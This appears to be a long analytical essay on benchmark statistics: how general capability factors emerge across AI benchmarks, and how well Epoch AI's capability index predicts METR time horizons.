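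The fall is much smaller if the older models stay in the sample. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. A permutation test dates a change to early 2024, but each sample contains all the models in the previous one, so the successive shares are far from independent. Ceiling effects may explain part of the fall. Once the best models all score near the maximum on a test like MMLU, the small differences between them are partly noise, and correlations drop even if the structure of their abilities stays the same.

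After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had masked, but most of it follows arithmetically from removing the component. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it makes the residuals sum to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

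MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59 after the removal, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which would fit a division between hard reasoning and routine execution. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 among models from the next six months, and each group had only a handful of models.

Nineteen models with complete data are enough to establish one large component, since dropping any one of them rotates it by less than 6 degrees and barely changes its weights. They are too few to determine when a second component appeared or which benchmarks belong to it.

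### Why the counts differ

The five studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the count.

| Study | Models | Tests | Agentic tests | Rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0 | Fit of the model | 2 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 0 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 2 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
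| Krakauer (complete cases) | 19 | 5 | 0 | Kaiser rule and parallel analysis | 1 |

**The retention rule** alone strongly affects how many factors a study finds. A threshold of 85% of the variance would keep one component in Krakauer's five benchmarks, at least two factors in the table of 156 models, and at least four in Burnell and colleagues' data, where three factors explain only 82%. With parallel analysis, Ilić and Gignac would have kept only one factor. Parallel analysis tends to miss small factors when one factor is very large, so the repeated finding of a single factor is partly due to the rule.

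**The range of models** determines how large the general factor looks. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and something specific to that benchmark. If the general ability has variance V among the models tested, and the specific part has variance U, any two benchmarks correlate at

r = V / (V + U)

A correlation of 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, means that V is about 3.8 times U. In a sample of models whose general abilities are only half as spread out, V is a quarter as large and the correlation falls to 0.48. With twelve benchmarks, the first component's share drops from 81% to 53%, although the tests are the same and the models' specific strengths vary as much as before.

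Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, gives a real example of such a difference in range. METR's time horizon scores cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and two benchmarks can easily put models from so short a period in different orders.

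The factors a study finds depend on the kinds of model it includes, as well as on their spread. Burnell and colleagues mixed raw language models with models tuned to follow instructions. Instruction tuning correlated positively with the reasoning factor (0.44) and negatively with the language modelling factor (−0.50), which helped to separate the two. All 60 of Maimon and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned, so this contrast could not appear in their data. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a similar dependence within BigCodeBench, a coding test. The test's second component separates models specialised in code from general-purpose ones, and every later component changes with the choice of models.

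**The mix of tests** limits which factors can appear. A factor needs several tests that share something the others lack. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because they included four tests of raw language modelling, such as predicting the next word of a text. The ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues used include no such tests, so that factor could not have appeared. A narrow set of tests can produce one dominant factor. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of 23 cybersecurity tasks, the first component explains 95% of the variance.

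Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A benchmark from a new category therefore adds less new information than one might expect from its label.

**Sample size** can raise or lower the number of factors a study finds. The cybersecurity audit had only ten models, so few that parallel analysis could detect only a very large factor. With so few models, a looser rule may keep a factor created by one or two unusual ones, as with InstructGPT and reasoning. Even a sample of 591 models contains fewer independent cases than that number suggests, because many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of the same few originals.

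### Whether agentic tests have a factor of their own

Most of these studies had no agentic tests, so they can't answer this question. Krakauer's full list includes SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software, but only 21% of the models had a score on it, and it isn't one of the core benchmarks.

Haznitrama and colleagues included two agentic tests, and both load on the general factor along with the exams, Terminal-Bench at 0.83 and τ-Bench at 0.82. The study could hardly have found a separate agentic factor, though, because only two of its ten tests were agentic. The general factor leaves about 30% of the variance in Terminal-Bench unexplained, and 33% in τ-Bench. Even if one shared agentic ability accounted for all of that variance, the second eigenvalue of the correlation matrix would be at most 0.64, and the usual version of parallel analysis never keeps a second component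 with an eigenvalue below 1.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a wider selection of agentic tests. Its data come from the 39 benchmarks behind the organisation's capability index, restricted to benchmarks created since 2023 and to models with at least eight scores. Many scores were still missing, and principal component analysis needs a full table, so Epoch AI estimated them. For each missing score, it took the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks and averaged their scores on the logit scale, giving the closest models the most weight.

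The first component of the completed table explains about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, as one would expect of a general factor. The second component has its largest positive weights on The Agent Company (tasks in a simulated office), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer), and an environment based on the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on tests of video and visual physics and on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis.

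The second component also separates models by developer. The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI suggests that this is because Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding, which did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. If so, the component reflects what two companies chose to train for up to 2025, and it could fade if their priorities converge.

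The method of filling in missing scores may have exaggerated the pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably other Claude models, so its missing scores would be based largely on theirs, making each family look more uniform than it is. The second component is not simply about agentic coding, because SWE-bench Verified has a substantial weight on the general component and is not among the main tests on the second.

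A four-axis Bayesian model from August 2026 has a much more explicit agentic dimension. It extends Epoch AI's index from one ability to four, using the compensatory form of item response theory. Three tests built around long tasks define the agentic axis: GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. The other three axes cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, and older question-answering tests.

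Four axes predict the scores much better than one. The models are compared by leave-one-out prediction, which adds up the logarithm of each score's estimated probability given all the other scores. On this measure, the four-axis model beats the one-axis model by about 1,000 (standard error 33) and a three-axis model by 191 (standard error 14).

Some of this advantage must come from separating people from AI models rather than from distinguishing among AI models. The table includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Ordinary people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, and a single axis can't produce both orderings. The table also has separate rows for the same AI model at different effort settings, so a held-out score often has a nearly identical one elsewhere in the data.

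The axes also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of the table has scores, and the statistical model must estimate four abilities from the roughly six scores a typical test-taker has. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. Getting a single set required two priors, or assumptions built in before fitting. One requires experts to be at least as good as less expert people at everything, and the other favors fits in which each new release in a model family improves on the last.

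With both priors, all ten runs produced the same axes, but four of them gave a second solution for the positions on those axes. That solution placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and moved 18 older or smaller AI models, but left the leading AI models where they were. Comparisons on this axis are therefore fairly stable between current models, but not between models and people.

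An agentic dimension recurs, but none of the tests that define it in the four-axis model are among those with the largest weights in Epoch AI's second component. The two results are also not independent, because one extends the index used in the other. No study has yet found an agentic factor by applying a strict retention rule to a complete table of scores that includes many agentic tests alongside other kinds.

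Agentic scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses results on 54 agentic benchmarks. Among eight models using the same harness, the first component explains 73.7% of the variance and the second explains 8.2%, so scores on different agentic benchmarks are largely correlated. With 16 combinations of model and harness, the first component's share falls to 67.1% and the second's rises to 10.1%, which the paper attributes to the harness. But most of the second component may have another cause, because it was nearly as large when every model used the same harness.

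*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks, most of them agentic, into a single capability score for each model. The resulting ranking agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's index (rank correlation 0.84), but progress has been uneven across types of task. Models have nearly saturated the tests of calling software functions and are improving fastest at programming, while office workflows remain the hardest. A single agentic factor estimated mostly from programming tests could therefore predict performance on office work poorly.

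## Why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together

A general factor can appear even when the benchmarks have no skill in common. Suppose AI models have two unrelated skills, and developers improve both by two units a year. If release dates run evenly over about three and a half years, progress alone gives each skill a variance of about 4. Each model also lies somewhat above or below the trend on each skill, with a variance of 1, and its position on one skill is unrelated to its position on the other. The correlation between the two skills is then

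r = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Among models released on the same day, progress adds no variance and the correlation is zero.

With twelve such skills, the first principal component would capture 82% of the variance, slightly more than the 79.4% in Zhu's leaderboard data. Across the whole period, a model's score on one skill would explain 64% of the variance in any other, but among models released on the same day it would explain none. A shared trend therefore supports rough forecasts of next year's models, as long as developers keep improving both skills at the same pace, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between models released at the same time.

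### Release date

Real scores contain a trend like this, but it doesn't explain all of the correlation between them. Among Krakauer's five core benchmarks, release date explains between 47% of the variance (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond). Date alone would make these two tests correlate at about 0.58, the square root of 0.47 × 0.72, and subtracting the trend would then leave a correlation near zero. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from each benchmark, the two still correlated at 0.47, and the other nine pairs correlated more strongly.

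The mean correlation after this adjustment was 0.71. Krakauer reports a mean of 0.82 before the adjustment, but 0.82 is also the mean for a wider set of eight benchmarks, and a first component with 90% of the variance implies a mean of about 0.87 for these five. Most of the correlation remains whichever figure is right, though the sample is only 19 models and the true trend may not be a straight line. Zhu made a similar adjustment on the larger leaderboard, and the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

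These adjustments can't isolate the effect of release date alone. Later models have newer data and better training methods, so adjusting for date also removes real progress in any general ability there may be. The correlation that remains need not reflect such an ability either, because it could come from differences in model size. Developers often release a small model and a large one in the same week, and the large one is usually better at nearly everything.

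### Model size

Kearns could examine model size because developers of open models publish parameter counts, the number of adjustable values in each neural network. The 4,395 models in his sample range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores cover 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short puzzles such as counting objects, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of items as people swap them. Across these subtasks, the mean rank correlation was 0.64.

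For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve relating the score to the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask. Subtracting the fitted curves lowered the mean correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and made a few correlations slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the total variance to 49%. Size therefore accounts for some of the shared variation, but much of it remains. A better measure of scale might have removed more, since parameter count ignores how much data a model was trained on.

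Kearns makes the stronger claim that the dominant factor found by an ordinary linear analysis is an illusory proxy for scale. His structured capabilities model combines factor analysis with a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from a model's scale. Each AI model's positions on five factors depend partly on its parameter count, and its scores depend on the factors through a logistic curve. The dominant factor does not appear when the structured model is fitted to the same data, which Kearns attributes to the inclusion of size.

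However, one of the two analyses includes size and a logistic curve, while the other includes neither. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and that version shows which change made the difference.

| Relation between factors and scores | Size included | Shares of common variance | R² of each factor with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Logistic | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
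| Logistic | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

The dominant factor splits almost identically when the analysis leaves out size, so the logistic transform causes the split. Adding size improved the information criteria AIC and BIC by about 3,300 points each, which is good evidence that size helps explain scores, but it slightly worsened the absolute fit (RMSEA, a measure of misfit, rose from 0.062 to 0.068).

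The general tendency can persist despite the split. All three of the larger factors in the structured model still correlate with the size of the AI model, which alone would make them correlate with one another at roughly 0.40 to 0.48. The method allows factors to correlate, so much of what the linear analysis puts into one factor may have moved into the correlations between the three. Kearns warns that the structured model is observational and can't support causal claims.

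His prediction test gives better evidence on whether the general factor is just model size. He held out each subtask in turn and estimated the factors from the other 18. He then fitted a line on the 80% of AI models with the lowest scores on the held-out subtask and predicted the scores of the top 20%. For comparison, he did the same with five principal components, and with parameter count alone, in place of the factors. The errors below are mean squared errors on the logistic scale.

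| Predictor | Average over 19 subtasks | Median subtask | Worst subtask (Temporal sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 | 0.53 | 5.88 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 | 0.68 | 10.09 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 | 1.76 | 25.29 |

The structured model beat the components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but 70% of the difference between their averages comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences. Comparing them subtask by subtask is more sensitive than the test Kearns used, but still gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the difference could be due to chance.

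On the median subtask, predictions based on parameter count alone have about three times the error of predictions based on other scores. Whatever these AI models have in common therefore includes much more than parameter count. Some of the similarity may arise because some are modified copies of the same original models.

### Preparation for the test

Models of the same size and date can differ in how closely their training data resembled a particular test. If a model does unusually well on medical questions, a table of scores can't show whether it has a distinct medical ability or its developer trained it on a lot of medical questions.

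Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, dealt with this by giving every model similar preparation for each benchmark. They used 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that each come with at least 1,000 training examples. They first tested every model as it was. Then they trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training examples, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on that benchmark's test questions. For a given benchmark, every model had the same training examples and the same choice of training settings.

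The benchmarks agreed much more after the training. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank all models identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and tau increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This means that, on average, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately at first, with a tau of 0.55, which the training raised to 0.84.

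The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Among Qwen models alone, it rose from 74% to 93%, which makes the score matrix nearly rank one. In a rank-one matrix, every score is the product of one number for the model and one number for the benchmark.

The variance outside the first component fell from 30% to 14%, so about half of what might have looked like separate abilities depended on how well each model's earlier training had prepared it. This result came from changing only the preparation of the same models. Correlations could not have shown it, because they only describe models as their developers left them.

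To check whether the extra training had created the agreement by making the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues measured, before any of that training, how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. For models that had not been tuned to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (tau of 0.78), so the order was largely there before the extra training. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (tau of 0.51).

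The experiment also bears on the suspicion that developers inflate the general factor by training for known benchmarks. Among these models, uneven preparation had been hiding part of the general factor. If the large commercial developers all train for every benchmark that customers watch, their models are prepared about evenly, much as in the experiment, and the general factor on their leaderboards will look stronger as a result. Scores on a task for which nobody has prepared would fit the pattern less well.

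It is unclear how far the result extends to current agents. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range favours a large general factor. The benchmarks are mostly short multiple-choice questions and include no agentic tasks. Repeating the experiment on the best models would be difficult because many newer benchmarks have no training data and some companies don't readily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. The result also concerns what a model can do after fine-tuning, so anyone who uses a model without it will still find the uneven strengths that fine-tuning removed.

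### One ability, or many improved in parallel

The correlation between benchmark scores doesn't establish whether a single ability lies behind them. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve everything together by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work.

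AI systems have improved both at a single task and at many tasks together. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became better than any human player but could do nothing else. The early large language models learned to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, and then overtook specialised systems on a range of language tasks.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that no developer has worked on. The two skills from the start of this section correlate at 0.8. If the contingent explanation is right, a third skill that nobody is trying to improve wouldn't follow the trend, so its correlation with the other two would be zero. Under the deep explanation, the trend is an improvement in one ability that all three skills use, so the third would also correlate with the others at 0.8. Testing ten models would usually be enough to tell a correlation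 of 0.8 from zero.

Such a task is hard to find. Benchmarks become popular because they measure skills people want, and developers work on those same skills, so existing scores look much the same in both cases. Comparing models released at the same time doesn't solve the problem, because a developer with a larger budget can spend more on every skill, which would produce correlations even between unrelated abilities.

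Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. It notes two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also tend to attract attention, which would bias any collection of unusual benchmarks towards the contingent view.

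The evidence is weak. Epoch AI considers the second component in its own data, which separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's, slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries may be better evidence, since they would have less need of it if general ability carried over by itself. But they might buy such material even if training on it does improve other skills. Zhang and colleagues' results fit parts of both accounts. After equal practice, one quantity nearly determines the models' rankings, as in the deep world, but scores before practice depend a lot on what each model happened to train on.

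The truth could also lie in between. Krakauer notes that psychologists have explained the general factor in people without assuming a single underlying ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes. Suppose there is a large pool of independent, equally important processes, and each test uses a random 80% of them. Any two tests will then correlate at about 0.8, even though no process is used in every test. A new task that uses the same number of processes, but draws half of them from outside the pool, would correlate with the old tests at 0.4. On this account, predictions from a general factor get gradually worse as the target becomes less like the tests used to estimate the factor. Krakauer also mentions mutualism, the theory that separate abilities become correlated because each helps the others develop.

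Which of these explanations is closest to the truth matters a lot for predicting performance in paid work. If the correlation is contingent on what developers choose to improve, factors would predict performance well in the occupations developers have targeted and poorly in the others. Even then, Epoch AI expects models to keep improving quite broadly, but only while developers can afford each improvement.

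### Benchmarks that change along with the models

Developers train models for known benchmarks, and people design benchmarks knowing what current models can do. Krakauer calls this a feedback loop. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this loop makes it hard to judge the size or speed of AI progress from any capability scale.

One of Lewis's main targets is Epoch AI's capability index, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Lewis accepts that the index puts models in roughly the right order. The distances between models are less secure, because they depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic curve, only shifted or stretched. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would give different distances.

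Benchmark designers make this problem worse by aiming new tests at the range where current and upcoming models differ. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, meaning they separate models more sharply. If so, the index could rise steadily while real progress slowed down. The procedure can distinguish a change in the models from a change in the tests only through its assumption about the curve.

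Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, and they appeared at about the same time as models trained to reason at length. Lewis suggests that the general axis shifted towards what these models did best, and that this may explain some of the acceleration the index shows in 2024. He acknowledges that the argument is weak, because the benchmarks may simply have become more discriminating, in which case the index would have corrected for the change properly. Older tests may also seem less discriminating only because most of the models with scores are recent and get close to the maximum on them.

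A change in what the general factor measures is a bigger problem for prediction than uneven spacing along its scale. Within the range of the data, a forecaster can handle uneven spacing by fitting a curve instead of a straight line. But if the factor mostly reflected knowledge questions in 2023 and mostly reflects long reasoning now, a relation between the factor and agentic work estimated on older models may not hold for newer ones.

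One reader replied to the essay that practically everyone working on these measures already agrees with it. Another argued that the positive correlations between benchmarks partly validate the index, and Lewis accepted this for the order of the models. A third asked what evidence would count against the criticism, and proposed re-estimating the index with other curves, or with only benchmarks older than the model being scored. Lewis expected the acceleration to survive the first test and shrink only a little in the second, but would not have taken either result as proof that the acceleration was real. Its disappearance would be much stronger evidence against it. This makes the test rather one-sided, and Lewis concedes that the data alone may be unable to separate a distorted scale from a real trend.

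Another commenter objected that Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon measure the same thing in different units, so steady progress on the first is the same as exponential progress on the second. Lewis largely agrees that they show the same picture, and asks whether either unit is proportional to capability. Treating the time horizon as proportional gives odd results. The essay lists 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so that single update would have added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

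## Predicting the length of tasks from a single capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon have risen so closely together that forecasters use the index to predict the time horizon. The index requires only published benchmark scores, so a forecaster can sometimes compute a model's value on the day of its release, whereas METR tests models slowly and skips some. The index fits the time horizons of past models very well, but its short record of predicting those of new models is much less impressive.

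### How the index is built

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. It uses the two-parameter form of item response theory, with each benchmark treated as one item:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b its slope (the discrimination) and σ the logistic curve.

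On the paper's scale, WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, their expected scores would be 3% and 65%, which would separate the two models far better.

Few models have been tested on both the oldest and the newest benchmarks, so the method depends on models in between to link them. If a model's WinoGrande score puts its capability at 1.60, its score on a newer benchmark helps to estimate how hard that benchmark is. Scores on the newer benchmark can then be used to estimate the capabilities of models that were never tested on WinoGrande. In practice, Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by minimising the squared errors,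 with a small penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and required at least four scores per model.

The formula doesn't fix the scale. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale with WinoGrande. Epoch AI explains that the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are at 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 index points.

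Epoch AI refits the index to all the data when new results arrive, which can change a model's value even if nobody has retested it. Gemini 3 Pro's value is 153.06 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 153.99 in another.

### From index points to hours

To relate capability to the time horizon, Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured, about 26 of them, and fitted a straight line to a random 60%. The line relates capability to the logarithm of the 50% horizon, t, in minutes:

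t = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

This gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, close to METR's figure. For GPT-5 it gives about 3 hours, compared with METR's estimate at the time of 2 hours 17 minutes.

On the other 40% of models, the line explained 85% of the variance in the log horizon (R² = 0.85). With so few models and a single random split, this high R² could be due to chance. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer data and 1,000 different splits, and found a median R² of 0.91.

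An R² of 0.85 still allows large errors, because the time horizons of Donahue's 19 models range from 4 minutes to 12 hours. With that spread, it implies a typical error of a factor of about 1.9, so a model with a predicted horizon of 10 hours could easily have an actual horizon of 5 or 19 hours.

Most single benchmarks predicted task length less well than the index did. Ho and colleagues could test 18 of their 38 benchmarks this way, and the median R² was 0.62. The graduate science test GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75. Six of the 18 beat the index, including the mathematics test FrontierMath at 0.97, but each of those six shared 13 or fewer models with METR's data.

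SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average for every model would have been more accurate. This is odd because the benchmark consists of software repairs and METR's tasks are also mostly software. Donahue found an R² of 0.86 for the same benchmark on 14 models, but calculated it on the same models used to fit the line. Results for single benchmarks are unstable with samples this small, and the main advantage of the index may simply be that it covers more models.

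The equation also implies that the horizon doubles when capability rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 index points. Epoch AI rounds this to five points per doubling and says only that the rule roughly held when the index was launched. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* repeats the rule for the 80% horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, which implies that the horizon doubled about every four months.

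The rule applies only to Epoch AI's own scale. Donahue calculated a similar index from the scores that developers report for their own models, and on that index a doubling takes about 11 points.

Even on the right scale, uncertainty in the index makes the forecast wide. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5 scores 150 and has a current horizon of 3.4 hours, so the rule that the horizon doubles every five points predicts 19 hours for Fable 5. The ends of the interval give 12 and 30 hours, without accounting for error in the rule itself.

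### How the predictions turned out

In December 2025, Epoch AI used its index to predict the time horizons of three new models. Mordi reports the predictions and gives an R² of 0.92 for the fit used to make them. METR later published the measured values in this table, which are taken from Donahue's list.

| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Measured | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.3 to 6.5 hours |
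| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 3.2 to 14.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.7 hours |

Two of the predictions fall inside METR's intervals and the third falls just outside, but the intervals are so wide that this is an easy test to pass. The predictions also rank the models incorrectly, placing Gemini 3 Pro first when METR measured it last. Ignoring the index and guessing 3.5 hours for all three models would have been at least as accurate for each.

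All three models came out within about three weeks, so the general upward trend could not distinguish them. Part of the error arose because METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. The switch raised GPT-5's horizon by about an hour and probably raised those of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 too. It can't explain why the prediction for Gemini was too high.

A likelier explanation is that Anthropic concentrates more on coding than Google does. Ho and colleagues had already found that their formula predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The predictions here are likewise too high for Gemini 3 Pro and too low for Opus 4.5.

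Another forecast, from February 2026, shows that an index can depend heavily on a few scores. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's method, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and fitted the horizons of eight recent models. The first result put Claude Opus 4.6 far above GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because of its ARC-AGI-2 score.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark results, including a very high score on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting the index with that one model added lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had any new scores. METR measured 12.0 hours for Opus and 5.8 for Codex, so the extra data had turned a correct ranking into a wrong one. However, the intervals for the two models overlap, so even the measured order is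 uncertain.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, and began publishing its values with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Donahue, it applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders therefore can't recompute it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used the AECI to judge the pace of Anthropic's progress, and estimated that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

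*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, uses regression to predict METR's time horizons from AECI values read off Anthropic's chart. The fit for the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it calculated the model's AECI from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used before, and the older models' values also changed. The consultant's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeated the regression, which lowered the earlier predictions by about a sixth.

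| Model | First prediction (50%, 80%) | Second prediction (50%, 80%) | METR's measurement (50%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 h, 2.6 h | 15.4 h, 2.2 h | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 20.0 h, 2.8 h | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 h, 5.5 h | 33.8 h, 4.6 h | Above 16 h, 3.1 h (early version) |

Only the Mythos predictions can be compared with measurements, and the comparison is poor. METR's tasks can't distinguish a 50% horizon of 20 hours from one of 40. The 80% horizon was measurable, and the first prediction was nearly 1.8 times the measured value. But METR tested an early version from February or March, while the AECI value was for the version launched on 7 April. The consultant notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between an early version and a later one on some hacking tests, and a similar gap in software engineering is plausible.

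Using the index based on developers' reported scores, Donahue also predicted about 16 hours at 50% and 2.7 hours at 80% for Mythos. Another forecaster using the same method on different benchmark scores got 40 hours. The R² was 0.98 in one case and above 0.99 in the other, so a close fit to past models evidently does little to narrow the prediction for a new one.

The choice of curve affects the prediction about as much as the choice of index. On Donahue's full set of 19 models, a straight line predicted 15.9 hours for Mythos, a quadratic 27.1 and a cubic 7.7, although all three had an R² of at least 0.94. Mythos lay about ten points above any model in the data, where there were no data to constrain the curves. Anthropic gave a related warning that few benchmarks are hard enough for its own index to place Mythos precisely.

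### Few models and a shared trend

Capability and time horizon both rise over time, so a high correlation between them is unsurprising. In Donahue's data, release date alone predicts the log horizon almost as well as the index does, explaining 93% of the variance compared with 95%.

The index does better among the 14 models released since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, where it explains 98% of the variance, compared with 94% for release date. If a linear time trend is removed from both the index and the log horizon, the residuals still correlate at about 0.8. This is evidence that the index contains information beyond the release date, at least in this sample. But the sample has only 14 models, several of them successive versions from the same two companies, and the December predictions had little success with models of the same age.

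The trends in the index and the horizon don't match exactly. If the log horizon were always a linear function of the index, both would speed up at the same time and by the same percentage. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both estimates are rough, so the gap may be noise. It could also arise if newer benchmarks had stretched the top of the index, as Lewis argues.

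Another problem is that the predictor and the target overlap. The index includes agentic benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, though not METR's own tasks, and the February forecaster added Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA. Some of the index's success must therefore come from using one set of agentic tests to predict another. That is still useful to someone who wants to avoid the cost of a METR evaluation, but it doesn't show that ordinary exam-style benchmarks would predict agentic performance. Outsiders can't judge the overlap for Anthropic's index because most of its benchmarks are internal.

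### How uncertain the time horizon is

Errors in METR's estimates limit how well even a perfect index could predict them. The estimates are least certain for the newest models, which matter most in an extrapolation. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy". The longest task in METR's set takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. To find an upper limit for a model, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and METR (2026) acknowledges that relatively few of these remain for the latest models.

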